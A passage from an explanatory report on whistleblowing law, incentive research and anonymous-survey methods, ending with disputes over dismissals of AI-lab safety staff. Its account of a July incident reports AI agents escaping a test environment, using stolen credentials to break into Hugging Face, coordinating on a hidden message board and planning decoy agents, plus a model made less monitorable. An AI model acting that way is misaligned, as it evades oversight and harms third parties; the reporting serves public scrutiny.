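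The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Florida, reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. Judge Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, wrote that a whistleblower does not hold a continuing position, as an officer does, because the role ends with the case, pays at most once, and cannot pass to a successor. The court sent two other arguments back to the Florida judge, both about whether the president has enough control over people who enforce federal law without working for the government.

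Three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in these constitutional arguments against qui tam suits, and Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) predicts that the issue will reach that court soon. Another appeal is pending in Texas, and the Janssen appeal went to mediation in 2026 after oral argument. The Justice Department still defends the law, and the government's power to end a suit like Jackson's helps that defence because it shows that officials keep some control. SEC awards would survive a ruling against qui tam suits because the SEC itself sues the wrongdoer.

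### Contracts that discourage reports

SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, prohibits any action to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An employee who has signed such an agreement may still believe that it forbids a call to a regulator.

The SEC first used the rule against an employer in 2015. KBR, an engineering company, had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without its lawyers' permission. KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had silenced. The rule is easier to enforce than a ban on retaliation because the wording alone can violate it, so investigators can read the contract and do not have to work out a manager's motives.

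Penalties later grew. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 over its employment and severance agreements, and in January 2024 a securities arm of JPMorgan paid $18 million over agreements with clients. Its parent company earned nearly $50 billion in 2023, so the larger penalty amounted to about three hours of profit. The embarrassment and the cost of correcting thousands of contracts may matter more to a company of that size. The SEC's report for 2025 mentions no penalties under the rule, but it is short and is not presented as a complete list of cases.

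The rule protects only communication with the SEC. It does not prohibit contracts that keep an employee from talking to a journalist, or to an agency with no role in the financial markets, though other laws may. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's contracts under the rule.

### Bradley Birkenfeld: prison, then $104 million

Birkenfeld, the banker who exposed tax evasion by clients of UBS, approached the American authorities in 2007. In 2009 UBS paid $780 million to settle the criminal case and agreed to identify some of its American clients. Prosecutors had also charged Birkenfeld, saying he had withheld what he knew about his largest client, a property developer, and about his own part in that man's tax evasion. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008 and began a 40-month prison sentence in January 2010.

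He left prison in August 2012, after about two and a half years. The next month the Internal Revenue Service, which has its own award programme, agreed to pay him $104 million before tax, one of the largest awards ever made to an individual.

The tax office judged his information extremely valuable, but the award neither prevented his prosecution nor shortened his sentence. The tax office and the prosecutors had dealt with him separately, and only the prosecutors could have promised him immunity. Most whistleblowers have committed no crime, so they don't run this risk. But they face the same delay, because the government pays only after it has collected from the wrongdoer, and they may need money and a job much sooner. The drug-industry whistleblowers whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed waited almost five years on average.

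A payment that arrives years later may still persuade people to report if they can afford to wait. A smaller but faster payment might be more persuasive to those who can't.

### Whether protection and money change behaviour

Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested a similar idea in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021). American states pay different unemployment benefits and raise them at different times. When benefits rise, losing a job costs the employee less, although nothing about the workplace has changed. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that complaints to OSHA about workplace safety increased when benefits rose.

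This is good evidence that fear of lost income keeps people quiet, because employees do not choose when their state raises benefits. However, states may raise benefits when workplaces are changing for other reasons, and the researchers had to adjust for this statistically. The complaints were about safety, not fraud, so the finding is closer to the AI case than most. But unemployment benefits replace only part of an ordinary wage, so they would do little for a researcher who stands to lose $2 million in shares, as Kokotajlo did.

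*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Aiyesha Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, studied the effect of larger payments using court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain from a qui tam suit. Where the expected gain rose, whistleblowers filed more suits. The government also investigated the suits for longer and joined a larger share of them, and more ended in a settlement.

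More reports are useful only if they reduce wrongdoing, which is harder to measure because nobody can count hidden frauds. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) compares companies that were newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that already faced them before 2010. The second group had state pension funds as shareholders, in states whose false claims laws let a whistleblower sue a company for defrauding the fund, so Dodd-Frank changed less for them. The likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12–22% relative to that group.

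That is a large effect for a law that pays a few dozen people a year, and it suggests that executives respond to the possibility of a report. The estimate assumes that, without the law, the two groups would have changed in the same way after the financial crisis. Companies with large pension funds among their shareholders may differ in other ways, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

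In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), Jaron Wilde compared companies whose employees had filed Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation complaints with similar companies. After the complaints, signs of misreporting and aggressive tax planning declined and stayed lower for at least two years. Some of this decline might have happened without a complaint, since a company at its worst has more room to improve.

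Wilde's result implies that a complaint can improve a company's accounts even if the employee loses the case, so the public may gain from a law that does little for the person who uses it. The low success rates that Moberly found therefore do not prove that the law has failed to deter fraud.

Companies can benefit from internal reports. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records from a firm that runs internal hotlines for about a thousand listed American companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. A one-standard-deviation increase in reports (roughly the gap between an average company and one that gets more reports than five in six others) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years,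 according to their 2018 summary for *Harvard Business Review*.

The hotline may not have caused all of this, since a well-run company probably encourages reports and also breaks fewer laws. Still, many internal reports are not a sign of an unusually corrupt company, and a manager who treats few reports as good news may be wrong.

### The objection that awards invite false or late reports

Critics have long argued that awards tempt people to invent or exaggerate wrongdoing. Awards also give a whistleblower a reason to let a fraud grow before reporting it, because the award is a share of the fine and a larger fraud brings a larger fine.

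Some reports are weak. The two people who sent the SEC the 12,000 tips had sent more than 14,000 the year before. In 2025 the agency barred five people from the programme for repeatedly filing frivolous award claims. But these filings mostly waste staff time. Someone who sends thousands of tips is unlikely to be responding sensibly to a financial incentive, because the SEC pays only when a tip contributes to a successful case. A false qui tam suit can do more damage, because the accused company may spend years and millions of dollars defending itself.

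Dey and colleagues found that the government joined a larger share of suits as rewards rose, which suggests that larger rewards did not mainly attract bad cases. In their study of large corporate frauds, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and qui tam suits are common, but 14% in industries where such suits were not available. The proportion of shareholder suits that proved frivolous was no higher in health care. Industries differ in many ways besides awards, but the two studies used different methods and their results agree.

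The evidence on delay is weaker. In 2025 the SEC paid 48 people and reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long to report. So delay is fairly common even among successful whistleblowers, but these figures don't show whether they were waiting for a bigger fine or afraid for their jobs. The rules discourage deliberate waiting. A late report can reduce an SEC award, and under the False Claims Act a second whistleblower generally cannot sue over a fraud that is the subject of a pending suit, so anyone who waits may lose any award to a colleague who sues first.

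Awards might also draw employees away from internal channels, which the hotline study suggests are valuable. The SEC tries to prevent this by allowing a larger award to someone who reported internally first. It also treats a tip as having arrived on the date of the internal report if the employee contacts the agency within 120 days. In the drug-industry study, 18 of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem inside the company. All 26 whistleblowers said that money had not motivated them to sue, though people who have received a few million dollars have a reason to say that even if it isn't true.

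The strongest safeguard against false reports is that the government pays whistleblowers only after a company has settled or lost. This works for fraud because fraud leaves records to check. An award for warning of a danger that has not yet caused harm would need another way to test whether the warning was sound. Until an agency had one, the evidence that fraud awards attract few false reports would be a poor guide to how many false warnings it would receive.

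## Models and experiments on threats, anonymity and reporting

Lawsuits and awards help employees only after they have reported something. Threats that keep employees silent rarely show up in court records or regulators' statistics, so economists have studied them with mathematical models and with experiments in laboratories and factories.

### How a threat keeps an employee silent

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modelled intimidation in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an employee knows whether a manager is doing something wrong, and an investigator decides whether to intervene. The investigator can't verify the employee's report. The manager sees any intervention but not the report. Before the other two act, he commits to punishing the employee if the investigator intervenes.

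Suppose the investigator intervenes after every report and never otherwise. The manager then knows from any intervention that the employee reported. He can threaten severe retaliation without having to carry it out, because if the threat works, the employee stays silent and nobody intervenes. The investigator receives no reports and can't tell whether the manager is honest or has intimidated the employee.

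Now suppose the investigator intervenes after 70% of reports, and also in 20% of the cases where nobody has reported. Reporting then raises the employee's risk of punishment by 50 percentage points instead of 100, so the same threat deters half as much. The manager could compensate by doubling the punishment. But to keep his word he would also have to inflict it in 20% of the cases where the employee stayed silent, and punishing loyal staff hurts him too.

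The drawback is that the investigator ignores some true reports and spends time on managers whom nobody accused. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the investigator cannot avoid this entirely, because one who responds too readily to reports will stop receiving them.

Babita Deokaran feared that withheld payments would alert people at Tembisa hospital. If her department had routinely held back random payments at every hospital for checking, a delay at Tembisa would have been less likely to alert them. This might not have saved her, though, because she had reported openly.

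The model also implies that an organisation cannot judge its reporting policy by counting complaints, since the count depends on both fear and misconduct. It can learn more by trying policies with different amounts of noise and comparing the complaints under each. If more noise leads to more complaints, fear was probably suppressing some reports, unless the extra complaints are false.

Heavier penalties for wrongdoers can make reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a powerful person who could abuse several subordinates. If a conviction would cost him far more than he gains from the abuse, he has a reason to limit the number of victims. A victim then suspects that the others have nothing to report and hesitates to be the only accuser. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence and abuse becomes common. One remedy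 is a lighter penalty. This result applies less well to a failed safety test that several people saw, because each knows that the others could confirm it.

### Adding noise to the record

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to staff surveys, using a technique called hard garbling. Employees answer yes or no to a sensitive question. The survey software records every yes as a yes, but also changes a random share of the noes to yeses. If the answers leak, anyone recorded as a yes can plausibly say that the software changed their answer.

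Suppose a company asks 100 staff whether a manager has pressed them to drop a safety concern. Five answer yes, and the software turns each no into a yes with probability 0.2. The record should then contain the five real reports and about 19 false ones (95 × 0.2), or 24 in all. If nobody had reported anything, noise alone would have produced 20. Each real reporter raises the expected count by only 0.8, since the software would have recorded that person as a yes 20% of the time anyway. The estimated number of real reports is therefore

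(24 − 20) / 0.8 = 5.

If a manager got hold of the list, about 21% of the names on it (5 out of 24) would belong to real reporters. To punish all five, he would have to punish the other 19 people as well.

This secrecy makes the company's estimate less accurate, because the number of false reports varies by chance. That number has a standard deviation of √(95 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 3.9, and dividing by 0.8 gives the estimate a standard error of about 4.9. The error is about as large as the number the company wants to measure, so the company could not tell five reporters from none. In a larger survey, with 2,000 staff and 100 reporters, the standard error would be about 22, small enough for the company to be confident that the problem was real.

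It can also reduce the error by blocking, which means fixing the number of false reports in advance. Before the survey, the software picks exactly 20 of the 100 staff and will record a yes for them whatever they answer. The only remaining uncertainty is how many of the five real reporters are among those 20, so the standard error falls from 4.9 to about 1.1. But a manager who knows that the software picked 20 people and counts 24 names can be sure that at least four are real, although not which four.

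In a team of eight with one reporter, the software should add about 1.4 false reports (7 × 0.2), for a total of 2.4. The estimate is then (2.4 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 1.

| | 100 staff, 5 reporters | 8 staff, 1 reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Expected names on the record | 24 | 2.4 |
| Chance that a recorded name is a real reporter | 21% | 42% |
| Standard error of the estimate | 4.9 | 1.3 |

Secrecy is weaker because a single reporter is already an eighth of the team. The software also has a 21% chance of changing none of the other seven answers, which would leave the reporter's name alone on the list. Measurement is weaker too. A record with two names on it is only 1.25 times as likely if one person reported as it is if nobody did, so the company learns almost nothing from it. More noise would restore the secrecy but make the measurement even less precise. To bring the 42% down to 21%, the software would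 have to change about 54% of the "no" answers, and the standard error would rise to almost three times the number of reporters.

Repeating the survey improves the measurement, but it can expose people who answer yes. Someone who answers yes three times appears on all three lists, while a colleague who always answers no has only a 0.8% chance of appearing on all three. The software could avoid this by changing the same people's answers every time, but then repetition would no longer average out the noise.

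In an older technique, randomised response, the employee adds the noise. They might roll a die in private, say yes on a one or a two whatever the truth, and otherwise answer honestly. But a frightened employee can ignore the die and say no. If everyone with nothing to report does that, every yes is a real report, and the die no longer protects the people who say yes. Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, showed that in theory randomised response is no better than asking directly. Hard garbling did beat direct questions in their laboratory experiments.

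### A garbled survey of garment workers

Boudreau, Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath tested hard garbling at two plants of a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone, outside working hours. Interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They asked some workers, chosen at random, directly, and told others that the system would record at least one in every five answers as a yes.

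In the comparison group, which was asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threats, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Garbling raised reports of threats by 4.5 percentage points, physical harassment by 4.4 and sexual harassment by 4.8, after the researchers removed the false reports from the count. Reports of physical and sexual harassment each nearly quadrupled.

The researchers checked whether the increases came from workers' confusion or from the interviewers' reassurance that it was safe to report. About 9% of the workers in the garbled group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers counted those workers as having answered no, the increases shrank only slightly, to between 3.6 and 3.8 points. To test the effect of the reassurance, interviewers followed the harassment questions by asking everyone directly about another sensitive subject,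 whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. The two groups answered alike, so garbling had not simply made people more trusting.

The interviewers also left out questions about team and supervisor for some workers and chatted about family and hobbies first with others, but neither precaution had a clear effect. The first result matters because companies often try to protect staff by collecting fewer identifying details. However, these workers were answering calls to their own phones and may have doubted that they were anonymous either way.

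The survey also gave a rough measure of how much the company's own channels had missed. Boudreau and colleagues calculated from workers' direct answers that 3.7% had reported threats internally, 1.0% physical harassment and 1.9% sexual harassment. The estimated true rates from the garbled survey were 13.5%, 5.7% and at least 7.7%. The channels therefore picked up about a quarter of the threats and sexual harassment, and about a sixth of the physical harassment.

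An estimated 72% of teams had at least one worker whom a supervisor had threatened, but only 17% of those teams had a second threatened worker. A company that waited for two people to complain would therefore have missed most cases. So many supervisors were involved that dismissing them all would have been very costly, so the researchers suggested that the company try to change their behaviour instead, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*.

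This is strong evidence that deniability makes people more candid, because it was randomly assigned. But independent researchers ran the survey, and no supervisor faced discipline because of any single answer. The estimates also assume that nobody made a false accusation. That is reasonable when reporting carries a stigma and brings no reward, but less so if a company starts dismissing managers whose teams complain. The AEA RCT Registry's *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* describes a follow-up trial that would compare higher and lower rates of noise in several other factories.

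### Legal protection and false reports

Legal protection also encourages reports, but some of the extra ones may be false. In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) tested this with a laboratory game about misconduct at work. Employees could report their employer truthfully or falsely, and prosecutors chose whether to investigate. The researchers compared "belief-based" protection, which only requires employees to claim they believed something was wrong, with the stricter "fact-based" protection, which depends on whether something actually was wrong.

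Belief-based protection produced more true reports and more false ones. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, so the protection deterred less misconduct than it should have. These problems were smaller under fact-based protection.

Legislatures would be wrong to apply the stricter, fact-based test to warnings about AI, even though the game's results seem to favor it. A researcher who thinks a model could escape its test environment can't prove it before it happens, so a fact-based law would leave that researcher unprotected when a warning is most useful. The false reports in the game were also deliberate, whereas most safety researchers who turn out to be wrong will have been sincere, and their reports may still contain something worth checking. Even so, an agency that receives many sincere but mistaken warnings may become as jaded as the prosecutors in the game,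 particularly if few of its staff can judge a technical argument.

### Rewards and commands

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, asked people in a laboratory to decide whether to report a manager whose law-breaking benefited the firm but harmed society. They varied whether reporting earned a reward, whether the public could judge the decision, and whether the public knew about the harm. Rewards made people much more likely to report. They did not substantially weaken people's other motives for reporting, although this is a common worry about paying for good behaviour.

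Public judgement made people more willing to report in some conditions and less willing in others, depending on what the public knew. This matters for safety failures because outsiders usually can't see the danger until someone has reported it. An employee may reasonably expect to be called an alarmist for reporting before a disaster, even if they expect to be praised for it afterwards.

Offering money can also discourage people from reporting colleagues. In a field experiment described in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Afghan education ministry employees reported confidentially on whether their colleagues had come to work. Fiorin randomized whether reporting an absence earned money and whether employees first saw examples of the penalties absentees might face. Payment could reduce reporting, which Fiorin attributes to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others. An AI researcher may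 feel this aversion more strongly about reporting a teammate who skipped a test than about reporting an executive who ordered the team to skip it.

In another laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that fines for staying silent were the most effective way to get people to report, and that even a plain command to report helped. A command costs a company almost nothing. A fine would be harsh on an employee who already fears dismissal for reporting, since they would then risk punishment whether they reported or stayed silent.

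Schmolke and Utikal also found that people hurt by the misconduct were more likely to report it than people who had profited from it or were unaffected. This is discouraging for reporting at AI labs, because the staff who know about a rushed launch often own shares that would gain value if it succeeded, and the people it might hurt are mostly outside the company. The garment workers were reporting what supervisors had done to them personally, a motive that witnesses to a safety failure usually lack.

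All of these laboratory experiments use small sums. They show that money matters, but we can't infer from a reward that sways a student how much would sway someone with $2 million in equity. The evidence from unemployment benefits has the same limit, although it comes from real jobs.

### Shunning and anonymity

Colleagues can punish a whistleblower without help from management. Reuben and Stephenson (2013), in *Nobody likes a rat*, put people in groups whose members could lie for personal gain and could report one another's lies. In groups with fixed membership, people reported lies often enough to make lying unprofitable. But when groups could choose their members, they generally shunned people who had reported lies, even if nobody in the group lied. Liars could then find each other and form groups where lying was common.

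The behaviour of the honest groups is the most worrying result for someone in a small industry. A company may turn down a known whistleblower even if it has nothing to hide, perhaps because its staff value loyalty or expect trouble. A researcher could then become unemployable without any agreement between companies for a blacklisting investigation to find. But the groups in the experiment gave up little by rejecting someone, unlike a lab short of specialists, and some employers may want a researcher with a record of speaking up about safety.

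Anonymity does not always increase reporting, even though it seems the natural defence against shunning. In *Influences on Students' Decisions to Report Cheating*, a laboratory experiment, students reported cheating about equally often through anonymous and named channels. They reported it more when their rewards depended on the whole group's test scores. Reporting rates were high overall, so perhaps anonymity made little difference because few students were afraid to report. Deniability made a large difference for the garment workers, who had far more reason to fear their supervisors.

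### Calls to company hotlines

A reporting channel also has to work. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by reporting four cases of alleged misconduct. According to ProMarket, he ran into an obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email, at one company in five. He described the field study in *The Difficulty of Being Good* and published it in 2020 as *Paper Versus Practice*.

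Some of these faults were probably plain neglect, but they affect employees much as threats would. Someone who has spent weeks working up the courage to call and hears a dead line may not try again, or may go to a journalist. The company may then take the lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong. A board can test its own hotline cheaply by having an outsider submit a realistic report and recording who answers and how soon.

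### From factory workers to AI researchers

The intimidation model does not depend on what people earn or what they know. Any manager who can see that an investigation has begun can try to work out who prompted it. The biggest difference at an AI lab is the size of the group. The clothing company could hide a complaint among thousands of workers, but only half a dozen people may know that a particular AI model failed a particular test, and the calculations for the team of eight show that noise can do little to protect a group that small.

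Software can garble only a yes-or-no answer, but a report about a safety failure also has to contain details. The model's name, the test date and even the writer's choice of words can reveal who wrote it. An anonymous channel, like the one California now requires large developers to provide, removes the writer's name but not these clues.

A developer with a few thousand staff could still use a garbled survey to find out how common a problem is. Its board could ask everyone whether a manager had pressed them to soften a safety finding. The board would learn the approximate rate across the company, and perhaps in its largest departments, but not which finding or which manager was involved. AI researchers would understand the method more easily than the garment workers, who averaged under seven years of schooling, but they would also spot its weaknesses sooner. An engineer who knows that the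 company logs activity on its laptops would want an outside organisation to run the survey, and would probably answer on a personal phone.

Specialists might also game the survey. A group that wanted to stop a launch could agree to answer yes, and their answers would look the same as real complaints. The garment workers had little to gain from doing this. A high rate of yes answers should therefore lead to an inquiry before any penalty for the managers concerned.

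For a small team, it would be better to add the noise to the inspections. Suppose a developer has 50 projects, and each quarter its auditors examine every project with a probability of 20%, as well as any project that someone has reported. If there is one report, they will examine about 11 projects, only one of them because of the report. A manager who sees the auditors arrive has little reason to suspect his staff, even if he has only six of them. This protection fails if the auditors immediately ask for the one test that failed, so they would have to run the same broad checks on every project they visit. It also fails if the manager can read his team's messages to the auditors, since the model assumes he sees only the investigator's actions.

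## AI lab cases from 2024 to 2026

At least four disputes between AI companies and former staff bear on how labs treat people who report safety failures. Three concern dismissals by OpenAI, and the fourth is a lawsuit against xAI. OpenAI said it dismissed the employees for misconduct, which they disputed. Very little of the evidence is public, so most of what follows relies on press reports and statements from the two sides.

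### Leopold Aschenbrenner and a security memo

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He shared it with colleagues and managers, and some weeks later, after a security incident, he sent it to members of the board. He said in a June 2024 podcast interview that the personnel department then gave him a formal warning for sending it to the board.

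OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, several months after the memo, for leaking information. The Information reported that the company had also dismissed Pavel Izmailov, a researcher who had spent time on the safety team, and that it was unclear what either man had leaked. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He says that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

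Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the company's troubles that summer, examines this account and notes that it is only Aschenbrenner's side. Aschenbrenner says he shared the document about six months before OpenAI accused him of leaking it, so the company had either just found out or gone looking through his past conduct. He also says OpenAI told him the memo was the reason it fired him rather than giving him another warning. OpenAI said the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

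If Aschenbrenner reports the remark about the memo correctly, it is unusually direct evidence of retaliation, but nobody has published a recording or letter that confirms it. Sending an internal planning document to outsiders without permission would also break the rules at most companies. Both the memo and the document sharing could have contributed to his firing, and under a contributing-factor standard, the memo's role might have been enough for him to win. He is not known to have sued.

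### Ryan Beiermeister and Devin Kim

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who was its vice president for product policy. She had objected internally to "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had told colleagues the feature could harm users and that the company could not reliably keep it away from teenagers.

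She lost her job in early January after a leave of absence, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. A male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to Ropek (2026) in *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot's "adult mode" reportedly fired*. OpenAI has denied any connection between her objections to "adult mode" and the loss of her job. The public dispute still consists mostly of these two statements.

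Unlike Aschenbrenner's, her alleged misconduct was unrelated to her warning. In a leak case like his, the employee may have broken the rule by warning someone. To judge her case, an investigator would have to find out whether the colleague's complaint was genuine and whether OpenAI had dismissed other managers over similar complaints. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence about who is right, because the company would have good reason to withhold even strong evidence to avoid exposing the colleague.

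In June 2026, Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, which had acquired xAI that February. The complaint gives only Kim's side, and its claims aren't established until a court has weighed the evidence or the defendants have admitted them. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and personnel records, which a press report can't do. Kim's case could therefore be more informative than the OpenAI dismissals, unless it ends in a confidential settlement. The case may take a long time, as Trevor Murray's against UBS did. Kim now heads an AI safety think tank.

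### The Hugging Face incident

The dismissals that became public on 1 October 2026 followed a security incident at OpenAI in July. A large group of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a closed test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and obtain information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a letter of 10 August published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), members of Congress complained that OpenAI had missed the incident for several days.

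OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and also gave information to Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR published a detailed report in late August. The agents had set up their own message board to coordinate and planned to "sacrifice" some agents as decoys so the rest could continue. These details appear in a letter to Sam Altman from Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026), which also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had limited the audit to one week of data. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts by the agents on an abandoned German website, spread over several weeks. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had already told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation, according to a September statement from Rep. Casar's office (2026).

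Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports this account, which House Democrats gave in October, relying on the *New York Times*. If the account is right, managers overruled the two employees, which is probably a more common response to an internal warning than punishment. They also left the complaint unresolved, and Miceli's survey found retaliation more likely when that is the case.

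On 3 September, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read that text for signs of deception. Astra reportedly uses a design that improves its performance but makes less of its reasoning visible. Blumenthal asked about "recurrent depth", in which a model runs through the same layers several times before it produces a word, doing internal calculations that people can't read directly.

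### Three researchers and an inquiry into a leak

The three people OpenAI dismissed had all worked on these problems. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. Mikita Balesni worked on the investigation and on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes these roles.

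They had raised concerns inside and outside the company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had campaigned internally to keep the workings of AI systems open to outside scrutiny. In September all three posted on X, either calling for AI companies to slow down or pointing to safety problems, according to a CNBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Blumenthal's letter of 9 September cites a post by Korbak as its source for Astra being less monitorable. The post concerned something OpenAI had itself disclosed, but most executives would still dislike seeing an employee cited in a senator's letter.

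The inquiry seems to have begun with a story that The Information published on 1 September about the technique behind Astra and the worries it had caused. OpenAI treated the story as a possible leak and tried to trace the source. During September, its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This account comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which takes it from the *Wall Street Journal*.

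The team reportedly found that at least some of the three had been using disappearing messages to write to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI suspected that they had passed him details of its model designs. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

The dismissals came about a month after the article. Korbak wrote that he was called to a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who said the company no longer trusted him. "A security guard took my badge and walked me out of the building," he added. He says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally. Each of the three describes a different reason.

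| Researcher | Reason for dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was following company policy |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

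Wang says the IT department never acted on her request. She later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being the source for The Information's story. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was "without precedent" and that the company was making up its policies as the work went on. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep frontier models monitorable and to let safety staff talk openly with outside experts.

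### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first explained its decision publicly on 1 October, saying the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) was among the early reports. On 9 October, the day after the letter appeared, the company called the matter a "significant breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the company's claim that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group.

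OpenAI denied that it was punishing the three for speaking up. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work, agreed with the three requests in their letter, and told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But the company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had violated.

These statements are consistent with one another but harder to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting, because OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when *Fortune* asked. If an executive did give him that reason, the company later left it out of its public explanation, which would be a mild sign of pretext. If Korbak mistook one example for the whole explanation, the accounts do not conflict.

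The three different reasons can also support either side. A company that wanted to get rid of three outspoken people might search each one's conduct until it found something. A company genuinely investigating a leak might also find three different breaches when it examined three people's phones and accounts. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know why the security team picked these three and how many other employees with access to Astra's design it questioned.

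OpenAI had serious reasons to worry about leaks. Weeks earlier, police had arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. That allegation is unrelated to the three researchers, but a company that suspects espionage in its offices will look harder at any unexplained contact. A technique that improves a leading model is also very valuable to competitors, and probably to foreign governments. Aschenbrenner had complained in 2023 that OpenAI guarded such secrets too loosely. Anyone who agreed with him should expect the company to investigate when a secret technique appears in the press.

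Disappearing messages make such an inquiry difficult because an investigator cannot tell whether a deleted conversation contained evidence of wrongdoing. Many people use them for privacy, and a person who works on AI security has better reasons than most to do so. Using them may also have hurt the researchers, since the deleted messages might have cleared them.

For a model like Astra, a trade secret and a safety warning can be almost the same information. Saunders's distinction between the two works well when the danger lies in a skipped test, because an employee can report that without saying how the model works, but it is hard to apply when the danger lies in the design. A researcher who asks an outside expert whether recurrent depth will hide a model's reasoning has to reveal something about how the model uses it. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*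 (Abdullahi, 2026) presents the case as this kind of conflict. One solution is to let a named outside evaluator see the design under a confidentiality agreement, with written rules on who may discuss what. The researchers say such rules were still being written while they worked.

Other evidence probably exists on OpenAI's systems. There should be a dated request if Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, and messages to Balesni's managers if he checked with them before sharing material. These records would predate the dispute, but the researchers lost access to them when they lost their jobs, and OpenAI can decline to publish them.

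### Whether the three were whistleblowers

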